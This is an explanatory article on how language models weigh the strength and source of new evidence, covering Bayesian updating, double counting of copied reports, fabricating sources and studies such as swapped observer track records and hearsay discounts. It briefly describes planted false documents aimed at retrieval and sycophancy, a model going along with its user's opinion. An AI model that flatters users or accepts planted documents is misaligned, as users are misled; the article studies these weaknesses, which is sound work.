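# How Language Models Weigh the Strength and Source of New Evidence

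## What does it mean to weigh evidence by its strength and its source?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model can repeat much of what people wrote in its training text without looking anything up. Increasingly, models also receive documents, and sometimes a document contradicts the answer the model would have given without it.

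Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a museum charges for entry, and it answers that entry is free. It then searches the web, and the first result is a travel blog whose author reports paying at the door. The museum may have started charging last spring. The blogger may also have confused it with the museum next door, or may earn a commission on unnecessary tickets. A chatbot with good judgement would be quick to change its answer for some pages and reluctant for others, depending on how strong the evidence is and who supplies it.

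Researchers have names for the parts of this situation. *Parametric knowledge* is what a model learned in training and can state without consulting a document (parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts). The *context* is the text a model receives for one task, including the user's message and any documents. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, a system searches for documents and a model answers from them. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between a document and the model's parametric knowledge, or between two documents. The *training cutoff* is the date after which a model's training data contain little or nothing. If the museum introduced its charge after that date, the blogger is right and the parametric knowledge is outdated. A *planted document* is a false one that someone has put where a model or its search tool will find it.

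In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked a model for a number, such as Angola's teacher-to-pupil ratio in 1984, and recorded the reply. They then told the model that a named news site gave a different number and asked for its answer again. The change between the two replies is the *update*. The site's name is a *credibility cue*, meaning any feature of a document that suggests how far to trust it. Other examples are an author's track record and a table of statistics.

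### How far one report should move a belief

For simple cases probability theory gives an exact answer, and Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

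The odds that a claim is true after seeing the evidence (the posterior odds) equal the odds before seeing it (the prior odds) times the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% probability to the claim that the museum charges admission. A travel writer who is right 90% of the time on such questions then reports that it does. She would report this nine times in ten if it were true and one time in ten if it were false, so the likelihood ratio is 9. The odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, which is a probability of 69%. If the writer were right only 60% of the time, the ratio would be 60/40, or 1.5, and the probability would rise only to 27%. *Source reliability* is how often a source's reports are correct, and in this simple case it alone determines the likelihood ratio.

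The effect of a report also depends on how probable the claim was beforehand. A report from the same 90% writer raises the probability of a claim from 50% to 90%, but raises one that began at 2% only to about 16%. A model that still disbelieves a very improbable claim after one good report may therefore be responding correctly.

A page is not evidence for a claim if its author would have written it whether or not the claim was true. For example, a firm that sells museum tickets on commission will say that the museum charges in either case, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%. This holds even if the page is long, well written, detailed and correct, because nobody could have learned anything about the museum from the fact that the page exists.

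### Two reports, or one report twice

Suppose a second writer, also right 60% of the time, checks for herself and reports that the museum charges. The odds go up by another factor of 1.5, and the probability rises from 27% to 36%. If she copied the first writer instead, her report adds no evidence and the probability stays at 27%. You can multiply the ratios only when the reports are independent, meaning that once you know whether the museum charges, one writer's report doesn't help you predict the other's.

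Wittgenstein's example of the mistake is a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) retells the example and adds an intermediate case, in which two different newspapers base their stories on the same wire-service report. Those two papers give the man stronger evidence than two copies of one paper, but weaker evidence than two papers with their own reporters.

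Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much more weight several agreeing reports from one source carry than a single report. In their artificial worlds, a source issues three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report is right 65% of the time. They varied how strongly the three reports tend to be right or wrong together. If the errors are unrelated, three agreeing reports carry the weight of three independent reports. At a correlation of 0.3 they carry the weight of 1.7, at 0.6 that of 1.3, and if they are pure copies, that of one. In the museum example, these weights raise the starting probability of 20% to 62%, 42%, 35% and 32%, respectively. The popular remedy of counting every source once is therefore exact for pure copies but discards real evidence in the other cases.

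*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, in general, one cannot tell from the text of reports alone whether they repeat the same evidence. In its example, three analysts all predict that a firm will default. In one version, the first has studied the audited accounts, the second has payment data from the firm's banks and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the other, all three have read the same credit-rating report and presented it with different arguments. The reports and the vote may be identical in both versions, yet the first trio justifies much more confidence. Telling the two trios apart takes information about where each report came from. Similar wording is not proof of copying either, since people who investigate separately can write nearly the same sentence.

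This matters in practice because software can now restate the same evidence with almost no effort. Bara had a language model extract an estimate from one document repeatedly, then combined the results as if each were an independent observation. As the number of extractions rose from 1 to 32, the share of cases in which the combined estimate's range contained the true value fell from 94% to 26%. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three messages from AI agents that share a model family, a document collection or an upstream tool may hold much less information than three independent messages.

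Some models count copies of a report as additional evidence. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), two small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and phi4, accepted far more lies about invented people when the number of reports and outlets rose from one to three. A note explaining that the reports shared one source made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro did take account of such notes, but the experimenters supplied the information about origins, so the result leaves open whether a model could work out the origins for itself.

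### When the source may be making it up

So far we have treated each source's reliability as a known number. It is usually uncertain, and that uncertainty limits how much even excellent evidence can change a belief.

Say the blogger posts a photograph of a ticket with a price on it. An honest blogger would have such a photograph with probability 0.8 if the museum charges, and with probability 0.04 if it does not (it might be a ticket for a special exhibition). The likelihood ratio is 20, and the probability that the museum charges goes from 20% to 83%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that this blogger fabricates, and that fabricators produce such a photograph 80% of the time whatever the truth. The two probabilities become

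- if the museum charges: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.80
- if it does not: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.42

The ratio has dropped from 20 to about 1.9, and the posterior from 83% to 32%.

Fabricators account for 0.40 of that 0.42, so a sharper photograph would hardly help. Even if no honest blogger could take such a picture at a free museum, the ratio would only reach 2. If fabricators produce the evidence as often as honest people do when the claim is true, the ratio cannot exceed one divided by the probability of fabrication. That limit is 10 for a 10% suspicion and 100 for a 1% suspicion. Adding separate scores for evidence strength and source reliability therefore doesn't work, because doubt about the source limits how much even an impressive statistic can support a claim.

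The photograph is also evidence about the blogger. Because a charge was improbable to begin with, an honest blogger had only a 19% chance of having such a picture, against 80% for a fabricator. Seeing it should raise the probability that the blogger is a fabricator from 50% to 81%. Surprising evidence from an unknown source counts partly for the claim and partly against the source, and the same calculation gives both results.

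How much the photograph counts for or against the charge depends on what one assumes about how bad sources go wrong. If the fabricators had forged tickets only for free museums, the ratio would have been 0.40/0.42, and the photograph would have counted very slightly against the charge. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares the main formal models that philosophers have proposed for partly reliable sources. All are Bayesian, but they behave differently because their assumptions differ. Experimenters therefore often have no single correct update to hold a language model to, but they can usually defend a ranking, such as that the 90% writer should move the answer further than the 60% writer.

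Psychologists studied how people weigh sources long before language models existed. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students identical articles attributed to different sources. An article on whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or to *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. Across four topics, net opinion moved towards the article in 23.0% of cases when the source was credible and in 6.6% when it was not. The students learned the facts equally well either way, so the source affected how much weight they gave the content, not how much of it they learned. Four weeks later, the gap in opinion change had disappeared. The main analysis included only 61 students.

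Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) named this general capacity in *Epistemic Vigilance*. People depend on what others tell them and risk being misled by mistakes or lies, and epistemic vigilance is the set of mental mechanisms that keeps this risk tolerable. It is compatible with trust, though not with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people have no fear of collision because everyone keeps half an eye on everyone else. They argue that a reliable informant must be both competent and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share what she really knows. The 60% writer is not competent enough to be reliable, and the fabricating blogger is not benevolent. They also distinguish vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe), and researchers who test language models have adopted this distinction.

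### Why one number cannot measure good judgement

Measuring only how well a model resists false documents, or only how readily it accepts corrections, doesn't show whether it weighs evidence well. Resistance is usually measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of targeted questions for which the model gives the false answer the attacker wanted. A model that ignores every document gets a perfect score of zero, but it also ignores true corrections. For example, it would keep telling visitors that a museum is free years after the museum began charging admission. If an experimenter counts only the corrections a model accepts, a model that believes every document gets the best score.

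Ashkinaze and colleagues address this with three separate measures. Correct defence is the share of cases in which a model that started with the right answer keeps it when a source offers a wrong one; a model that never changes its answer scores 100%. Source discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and the reliability of the source. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between the size of the update and how much closer to the truth the new claim would bring the model. A model cannot score high on either correlation by being stubborn or credulous, because a model that always moves equally far shows no correlation.

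The same problem arises when an engineer tries to repair a gullible model. Suppose a model raises its confidence in a claim from 20% to 69% after reading either travel writer, though only the 90% writer justifies that increase. The engineer adds an instruction to be careful. If the model now reaches only 27% after either writer, it treats the weak source correctly but updates too little on the strong one. This is *blanket scepticism*, which means updating less on all evidence. If it still reaches 69% after the 90% writer but only 27% after the other, the instruction has produced *selective discounting*, which means updating less on bad evidence and as much as before on good evidence. A test made up entirely of false documents cannot distinguish these outcomes, and most people would read either result as a success.

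In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) told models to check the statistics they were given. Every model that came to trust impossible figures less also came to trust valid figures less. Studies therefore have to report both errors, trusting impossible figures and distrusting valid ones, for the same model under the same instructions.

Averaging the two errors doesn't work, because faults can cancel. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with its user's opinion. In models that generally updated too little, the user's opinion sometimes pushed the final estimate closer to the Bayesian one, which reduced the error without improving the judgement.

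### Three ways to read an update

Researchers can measure how much new evidence changes a model's position by looking at the answer it chooses, the probability it states, or the probabilities it assigns to possible words before it generates any text.

The chosen answer is what users see, and it is the crudest of the three. In the museum example, the 90% writer and the trusted photograph each raise the claim's probability from 20% to past 50%, so the answer should change. After one 60% writer, two 60% writers or the suspect photograph, the model should still answer that entry is free. An experimenter who records only answers would see no update in these cases and could not tell whether the model was properly cautious or had ignored the evidence.

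A model's answer also doesn't show how much new evidence it would take to change it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a 50% chance of heads, but one further head should raise the first estimate to 60% and the second only to about 51%. They gave nine open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) evidence from 64 tosses and measured how many new tosses it took to outweigh it. The correct number is 64. It took between 20 and 53 new tosses, depending on the model, when the old tosses were listed one by one, and between 9 and 151 when they were summarized as counts. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first worked out the counts in writing, it took 58 to 67 new tosses in either format.

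The second method is to ask the model for probabilities. Atwell and colleagues ask for four: its prior, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, the probability of the evidence if the claim is false, and its posterior. They then use the first three to calculate what the posterior should have been. The method needs no correct answer, so it also works on moral and cultural questions, and it reveals both over-updating and under-updating. However, it tests only whether the model's figures are consistent with each other, so a model with absurd but consistent figures would pass. Atwell and colleagues treat the numbers as commitments in the model's output and make no claim about what goes on inside it.

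*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether a model's stated probability predicts its other answers. It put 16 differently worded questions to each model about the same cases, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether a player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. In the most capable models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. It was much less predictive in weak models such as Gemma 3 4B. The stated number is therefore a fair measure for recent models but a doubtful one for many of the models in the older experiments. Shao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that models can recognise the better of two sources and still not follow it, so asking a model which source is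 better cannot replace measuring how much it updates.

The third method measures the probabilities behind a model's reply. Before producing each token (a word or piece of a word), a model computes a probability for every possible token. An experimenter with access to these probabilities can compare the probability of "free" before and after the document, and so detect changes too small to alter the answer. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) used token probabilities to measure prior, likelihood and posterior, then compared each model's update with the one Bayes' rule required. Across five model families, the two correlated at between about 0.5 and 0.75, and more strongly in larger models. Every model updated too little, typically a third to a half as much as the rule required. None of the models had more than about 15 billion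 parameters or any training as an assistant, and Imran and colleagues doubt whether token probabilities capture the beliefs a model would act on.

Token probabilities also depend heavily on the text just before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took existing answers from five small open models and measured the probability of the same words after different prompts. The average was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In 8 of their 20 combinations of model and dataset, the choice between these prompts alone determined whether token probabilities or stated confidence looked better calibrated. This may partly explain why earlier comparisons disagree. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review that found stated confidence less reliable and more inflated than token probabilities, while Atwell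 and colleagues cite evidence for the opposite.

A model's stated probabilities and its token probabilities can even lead to opposite conclusions about how it treats evidence. Li and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B what chance of heads a source with a known track record had given. The model's stated estimate followed the source, but its token probabilities for the next toss ignored the source almost entirely, with a slope of 0.01 where 1 would mean following it fully. When they showed the model 64 actual tosses instead, the token probabilities followed the evidence and the stated estimate barely changed. An experimenter who measured only one kind of probability could therefore find clear evidence that Llama-3.1-8B follows testimony or that it ignores it, depending on which kind they measured.

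## Do models follow stated reliability and evidence strength?

The most direct way to test whether a model weighs its sources by reliability is to include each source's track record in the prompt. Otherwise, a model that trusts the wrong newspaper may never have learned which newspaper is more accurate.

### When two observers swap track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models 500 short fictional cases. In one case, a reference binder is in either the upper or the lower cabinet. A trusted record gives its location at 10:00, but two observers later disagree about where it is. The prompt lists each observer's results in eight earlier cases with known answers, where one was right seven times and the other four. The model has to choose the cabinet that the evidence supports better.

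Every case has two versions, identical except that the observers swap track records. Suppose the first observer reports the upper cabinet and the second reports the lower. The *swap effect* is the percentage of cases in which the model chooses the lower cabinet when the second observer has the better record, minus the percentage when the first observer does. The effect is 100 points for a model that always sides with the observer with the better record and 0 for a model that ignores the records. In separate conversations, Zhang and colleagues asked each model which observer had the better record.

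Eight of the models named the better observer at least 98% of the time, yet their swap effects ranged from 0 to 100. The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched cases. Its last two columns show how much the models' choices changed when the evidence was clearer and when it was independent, again in percentage points.

| Model | Names the better observer (%) | Swap effect | Clearer evidence | Independent evidence |
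|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0 | 88.3 | 7.1 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0 | 73.0 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8 | 33.0 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 8.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

GPT-5.4 named the better observer every time, but swapping the records changed only about 6% of its choices on balance. Failure to notice the records doesn't explain this, because the swap effects hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues counted only cases in which a model had named the better observer correctly in both versions. All eight models could also follow the stories, choosing correctly in about 97% to 100% of cases once a further trusted record settled where the binder was.

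Taken at face value, a report from the better observer has a likelihood ratio of 7, because she is right seven times for every time she is wrong. A report from the other observer has a ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence either way. A model could reasonably give the same answer in both versions only if the rest of the case already made one cabinet more than 87.5% probable. Zhang and colleagues mark neither choice as wrong, since the disagreement remains open, but a swap effect of zero across 300 cases is hard to defend.

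Newer models did not always score higher. Three successive Qwen models with 27 billion parameters scored 0.7, 4.0 and 0.0, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 6 and its GPT-6 Sol scored 100.

The gap between identifying the more reliable observer and using that information may be somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because naming the better of two unequal records is easy. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 identified the tie in 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 32% and Qwen3.5-27B in none. Of the twelve models with published figures on ties, only Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol identified them reliably, and both had large swap effects. Some of the others may have processed the records too superficially to use them.

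The Qwen models also answered with their reasoning mode switched off, while the commercial models ran at their providers' usual settings. Li and colleagues found that models gave 64 coin tosses roughly the right weight once they had written out the counts, so a reasoning step might have helped here too. The forced choice between cabinets also hides smaller changes in probability. Zhang and colleagues raised the swap effect in two of the Qwen models by changing the prompt, so the low scores are not a fixed limit.

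### Clearer evidence and independent evidence

For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues wrote eight versions of each case in which the two reports agree, one for each combination of three contrasts. The first is whether both observers have been right seven times out of eight or four times out of eight. The second is whether the evidence identifies its object fully or only partly. For example, a photograph might show the binder's whole identifying tag or just the beginning of it. The third is whether the two reports come from separate observations or a single shared one.

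A photograph of the whole tag is better evidence than one of only part of it, since a partial tag might belong to a different binder. Showing the whole tag changed the models' choices by only 1 to 15 points. The effect was largest in two small models, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which had barely responded to the swap. The right size for the effect depends on how many binders have tags that begin the same way, so these figures show which models respond to clarity but not whether they respond by the right amount.

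The commercial models rank in almost the opposite order on their response to independence as on their use of track records. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which made limited use of track records, responded most strongly to whether the reports had separate origins. GPT-6 Sol, which always followed the track records, hardly responded to this.

GPT-5.4 responded to observers' independence almost as strongly when they were right half the time as when they were right seven times in eight. With only two cabinets, an observer who is right half the time provides no information, and neither do two such observers who agree, even if they are independent. The observers' track records changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 11 points. In effect, it counted independent reports with little regard for the observers' reliability, so these results don't show that GPT-5.4 understands corroboration and GPT-6 Sol doesn't.

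In the same eight versions, track records changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94 points. That leaves at most 6 points for any other feature, so the model's score of 0.7 cannot show that it ignores independence. In a simpler comparison that left more room for an effect, two messengers passed on either one shared record or two independent ones. This difference changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points and GPT-5.4's by 75.

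The simpler comparison also measured the effect of repeating a record. Claude Opus 4.7 changed its choices by 17 points when one messenger repeated a record, and by another 10 when a second messenger passed on the same record. Adding an independent record changed them by 27 points, so the two copies together had about as much effect as independent evidence. The copies changed GPT-5.4's choices by only 3 points and 1 point. When a record was repeated, GPT-6 Sol's choices moved 23 points in the opposite direction, as if the repetition counted against the report.

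### Witnesses with a stated accuracy

Track records of seven and four out of eight allow only one comparison. *Resist, Update, Reject* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) varied stated reliability in steps from 50% to 95%. The model first received clues that gave one answer a known probability. A second source then gave the opposite answer and stated how often it was right.

The correct response follows from the odds form of Bayes' rule. If the first answer has probability p and the source is right with probability r, the odds of the first answer become

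$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-r}{r}$$

These fall below 1 exactly when r > p, so the model should switch only if the source's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own answer. For example, suppose a chatbot is 80% sure that a museum is free, and a writer reports that it isn't. If the writer is right 75% of the time, the chatbot's confidence should fall to 57% and it should keep its answer. If the writer is right 90% of the time, its confidence should fall to 31% and it should change its answer.

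Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024, followed this rule in 64% of cases before any special training. Its willingness to switch correlated only weakly with the stated accuracy (rank correlation 0.29). In a related test, it accepted a reliable source's answer 67% of the time, but kept its own answer only 52% of the time against a source described as right half the time. Job titles also interfered. Against "a senior expert" with a stated accuracy of 50%, no better than a coin flip, it kept its answer in 44% of cases.

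Li and colleagues told models that a source had been accurate 95% or 55% of the time in earlier forecasts, and gave them the source's estimate of a coin's chance of heads. They then showed the models sixteen real tosses. A sensible reader would discount the 55% source from the beginning and abandon either source if the tosses clearly contradicted it. Of six open-weight models, only Qwen3-32B did both. Llama-3.1-8B kept the source's estimate whatever the tosses showed. The other five revised their estimates, but the weight they gave the source's statement ranged from the equivalent of 11 tosses to 288.

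Even these results depended on the question, which was how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses. Li and colleagues also asked for the probability of heads on the next toss, which an ideal reasoner would treat as the same question. Asked this way, Llama-3.1-8B did revise its estimate, and in the other models the weight of the source's statement fell by factors of 3 to 29.

### Sample sizes and weights on the evidence

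Evidence can also be strong because there is a lot of it. In the coin experiment by Li and colleagues, a summary of 64 tosses should take eight times as many new tosses to outweigh as a summary of 8. In the three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, it took between 0.7 and 3.5 times as many, so some of them gave the larger sample no more weight than the smaller one. Two larger models did give the larger sample more weight, five times as much in Qwen3-32B and fifteen times as much in Qwen3.8-27B. The latter treated the 64 summarised tosses as worth more than 128.

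Psychologists have found a similar weakness in people, whose confidence depends more on how striking a result is than on how much data supports it. The weakness may be fading in models. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight close to 64 whether they were presented as a summary or a full list, although Claude Opus 5.5 has a reasoning step that users cannot turn off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 55% to 73% of the weight it gave the list.

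A more general way to measure such errors comes from experimental economics. In 1980 the economist David Grether added two adjustable weights to Bayes' rule, which *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) applies to people:

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \beta \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} + \alpha \log\frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Here α is the weight on the likelihood ratio and β is the weight on the prior odds. Both equal 1 for someone who follows Bayes' rule. Someone with α below 1 reacts too little to the evidence, and someone with β below 1 pays too little attention to how probable the claim was beforehand. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, a report from the travel writer who is right 90% of the time raises the estimated probability that the museum charges from 20% to 43%, instead of to the correct 69%. *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology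 experiments for language models, estimates the same two weights from a task in which the model sees a coloured ball and judges which of two urns it came from.

The two weights could help distinguish blanket scepticism from selective discounting. An experimenter could estimate α separately for good and bad sources and test whether an instruction to be careful lowers both values or only the one for bad sources. A change in α for good sources would matter even if the model still ranked the sources correctly.

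The numerical evidence on this question is thin. Only Yang and Yeung's experiment varies a source's accuracy in small steps, and the untrained model they report in detail has seven billion parameters. Li and colleagues compare two levels, and their coin has no prior history or real-world plausibility to complicate the judgement. Zhang and colleagues test much stronger models but record only a choice. None of the three gives a test's hit rate and false-alarm rate separately, although the likelihood ratio depends on both. A medical test that detects 90% of cases has a ratio of 9 if it gives a false alarm in 10% of healthy people, but only 1.8 if it gives one in 50%. These experiments therefore can't show whether a model uses only the hit rate and treats two such tests alike.

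### The same sentence as fact and as hearsay

People rarely state their accuracy as a percentage. More often the only hint is whether their wording presents a claim as known or as something somebody said. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) isolated this difference by introducing the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". Suppose a model has read that the ground is wet and passers-by are holding umbrellas, and is asked how likely it is that it rained. News of a water-splashing festival nearby should lower the probability, but presumably by less if the news is only hearsay.

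Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a combination of a model and a way of running it, on up to 240 pairs of sentences about everyday scenes. One sentence in each pair made a claim more probable and the other made it less probable. When the new sentence was presented as something learned, the average probability moved 16 to 29 points in the right direction. When it was presented as something somebody had merely said, the movement was 2.0 to 8.9 points smaller in 13 of the configurations. The other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B, showed no reliable difference.

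| Model | Movement when learned (points) | Reduction when "someone said" it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high reasoning effort) | 28.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-8B (run locally) | 18.6 | 2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 |

Hearsay had roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths as much effect as an established fact in the 13 configurations with a reliable discount. Gemini 3.8 Flash discounted hearsay by 4.1 points at both low and high reasoning effort.

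The average is smaller partly because more updates went the wrong way. When sentences were turned into hearsay, the share that moved the probability in the wrong direction rose from 9.2% to 11.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2. Doubt about a speaker justifies a smaller update, but it justifies an update in the opposite direction only if the speaker is wrong more often than right, and nothing in the prompt suggests that.

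The discount for hearsay also depended on whether the evidence supported or opposed the claim. OLMo-2 raised probabilities by 14.4 points for supporting facts and 4.7 for supporting hearsay, but hearsay against a claim had as much effect as fact. GPT-6.1 Sol, by contrast, mainly discounted hearsay against a claim. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, these models are not using the same estimate of how far to trust "someone" for evidence on both sides of a claim.

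Nobody can say from this experiment whether the discounts are too large or too small. The people who wrote and checked the sentences recorded which way each should move the probability, but not how far. The anonymous speaker's reliability is unknown as well, and even knowing it would not be enough. Let u be the probability that the new sentence is true before anyone reports it, and q its probability afterwards. If the report matters only because of what it says about that sentence, hearsay deserves this share of the full update:

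$$\frac{q-u}{1-u}$$

GPT-6.1 Sol kept about four-fifths. If the sentence was initially as likely to be true as false, that is correct for a speaker who is right 90% of the time, because q is then 0.9. If the sentence initially had only a 20% chance of being true, q would have to be 0.84, which requires a speaker who is right about 95% of the time.

The discounts are also small compared with other influences on the models' estimates. When asked the same question twice, Qwen3-8B gave probabilities that differed by almost 10 points on average, so its 2-point discount is detectable only across hundreds of sentences. Asking OLMo-2 for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced its movement by 13.7 points, nearly three times the effect of hearsay. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay had the larger effect, reducing movement by 5.4 points, compared with 2.5 for the change in format.

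In an earlier experiment, *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o science questions and supplied evidence from either a professor's peer-reviewed paper or an anonymous blog post. They also compared detailed with vague evidence, recent with older findings, and controlled experiments with casual observation. In every comparison, the models stated higher confidence when given the stronger evidence, but their answers were not always more accurate, nor their confidence always better calibrated.

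All of this evidence supported the correct answer, so the result shows that the two models distinguished a professor from an anonymous blogger when stating their confidence, but not that they would have resisted a wrong claim from the blogger. A language model wrote the evidence, so the strong and weak versions may also have differed in more than their source.

Kim and colleagues also tested explanations that reached the right answer through a guess or a vague memory. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 73% to 88%, while its stated confidence fell from 93% to 90%. With proper evidence, its stated confidence rose to 99%. By that measure, GPT-4o adopted the guessed answers but treated the guesses as weak evidence. However, confidence measured by token probabilities and repeated sampling rose slightly. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models handle unreliable evidence poorly.

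### Why coherent updating is not enough

Imran and colleagues define the *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* (BCC) as the correlation between a model's actual updates and those that Bayes' rule requires. In one of their examples, a speaker says that she prefers reading social observers. They measure the probability the model assigns to that remark if her favourite author is Jane Austen, and again if it is William Shakespeare. The ratio of these probabilities gives the update that Bayes' rule requires. They then measure how much the remark actually changes the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare.

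With c₁ and c₂ for the two possibilities and x for the evidence, the coefficient across 6,460 comparisons is

$$\text{BCC} = \text{corr}\left(\log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)},\ \log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)}\right)$$

The coefficient rose from 0.66 for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.74 for the one with 8 billion, and from 0.67 for the Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion to 0.74 for the one with 15 billion. Across all the models tested, its correlation with the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906. Imran and colleagues point out that an earlier study found GPT-4 no more consistent in this respect than GPT-3.5. They suspect that the earlier study's measure, which was based on the size of the errors, penalised models for making more confident predictions.

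BCC is a correlation, so a model that always makes exactly half the required update still has a perfect BCC of 1. The slope, which is the fraction of the required update that a model makes, therefore matters too. It plays the same role as Grether's α, but with the model's own likelihoods in place of known ones. The slope was well below 1 in all these models.

Because BCC is calculated from the model's own likelihoods, a high score also doesn't show that the model accounts for how reliable its sources are. The gullible model, for example, raises the museum's chance of charging to 69% after either travel writer's report. If it treats both writers as right 90% of the time when one is right only 60% of the time, both updates still follow perfectly from its likelihoods, and its BCC and slope are both 1. Imran and colleagues did not vary who supplied the evidence, so their test could not have caught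 this error. Atwell and colleagues varied whether an opinion came from the user or an unnamed third person, but they too judged the result against the model's own probabilities. To catch the error, an experimenter would have to set the writers' accuracy and check the model's likelihoods against it.

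## Do models believe reputable sources more than dubious ones?

Web pages almost never state how often their publisher has been right, so readers and language models have to judge by the publisher's name. Experiments that vary only the name therefore test both whether a model knows which sources are more reliable and whether this knowledge affects its answer.

An early experiment found that labelling a page with a more reputable source had almost no effect on models' answers. In *Do Metadata and Appearance of the Retrieved Webpages Affect LLM's Reasoning*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave eight models 125 yes-or-no questions about things that don't exist, such as a project to edit the genes of leopards. Each question came with one page supporting yes and one supporting no. They labelled one page as coming from Wikipedia and the other as coming from WordPress, which mostly hosts personal blogs,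 and then swapped the labels. When the models explained their reasoning, the swap made no significant difference. When asked to answer immediately, GPT-4-turbo answered no to 83% of questions if the page supporting no was labelled Wikipedia, and to 74% if it was labelled WordPress. Claude 3 Sonnet leaned slightly towards WordPress.

The models did respond to some labels. When the prompt gave the current date, GPT-4-turbo answered "no" 20% of the time if the page arguing for "no" was dated 2020 and the page arguing for "yes" was dated 2024. Swapping the dates raised that share to 93%. The models also named Wikipedia as the more trustworthy site when asked directly.

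### A ranking of invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found a much more consistent response to sources in 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a woman's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The invented sources included civil registries, local newspapers, people with common American names and social media accounts such as @GrantedMortal7505. Because the sources were invented, the models could have learned only about other sources of the same type.

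Schuster and colleagues first recorded the probability of each answer without any sources, then added the sources and measured the change:

$$\text{source preference} = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

Suppose a model gives one nationality a probability of 50%, and this rises to 60% when a civil registry supports that nationality and a social media account supports the other. The model's preference for the registry is then 10 percentage points. Every pair of tables appeared in both orders, because models often favour whichever option comes first or last.

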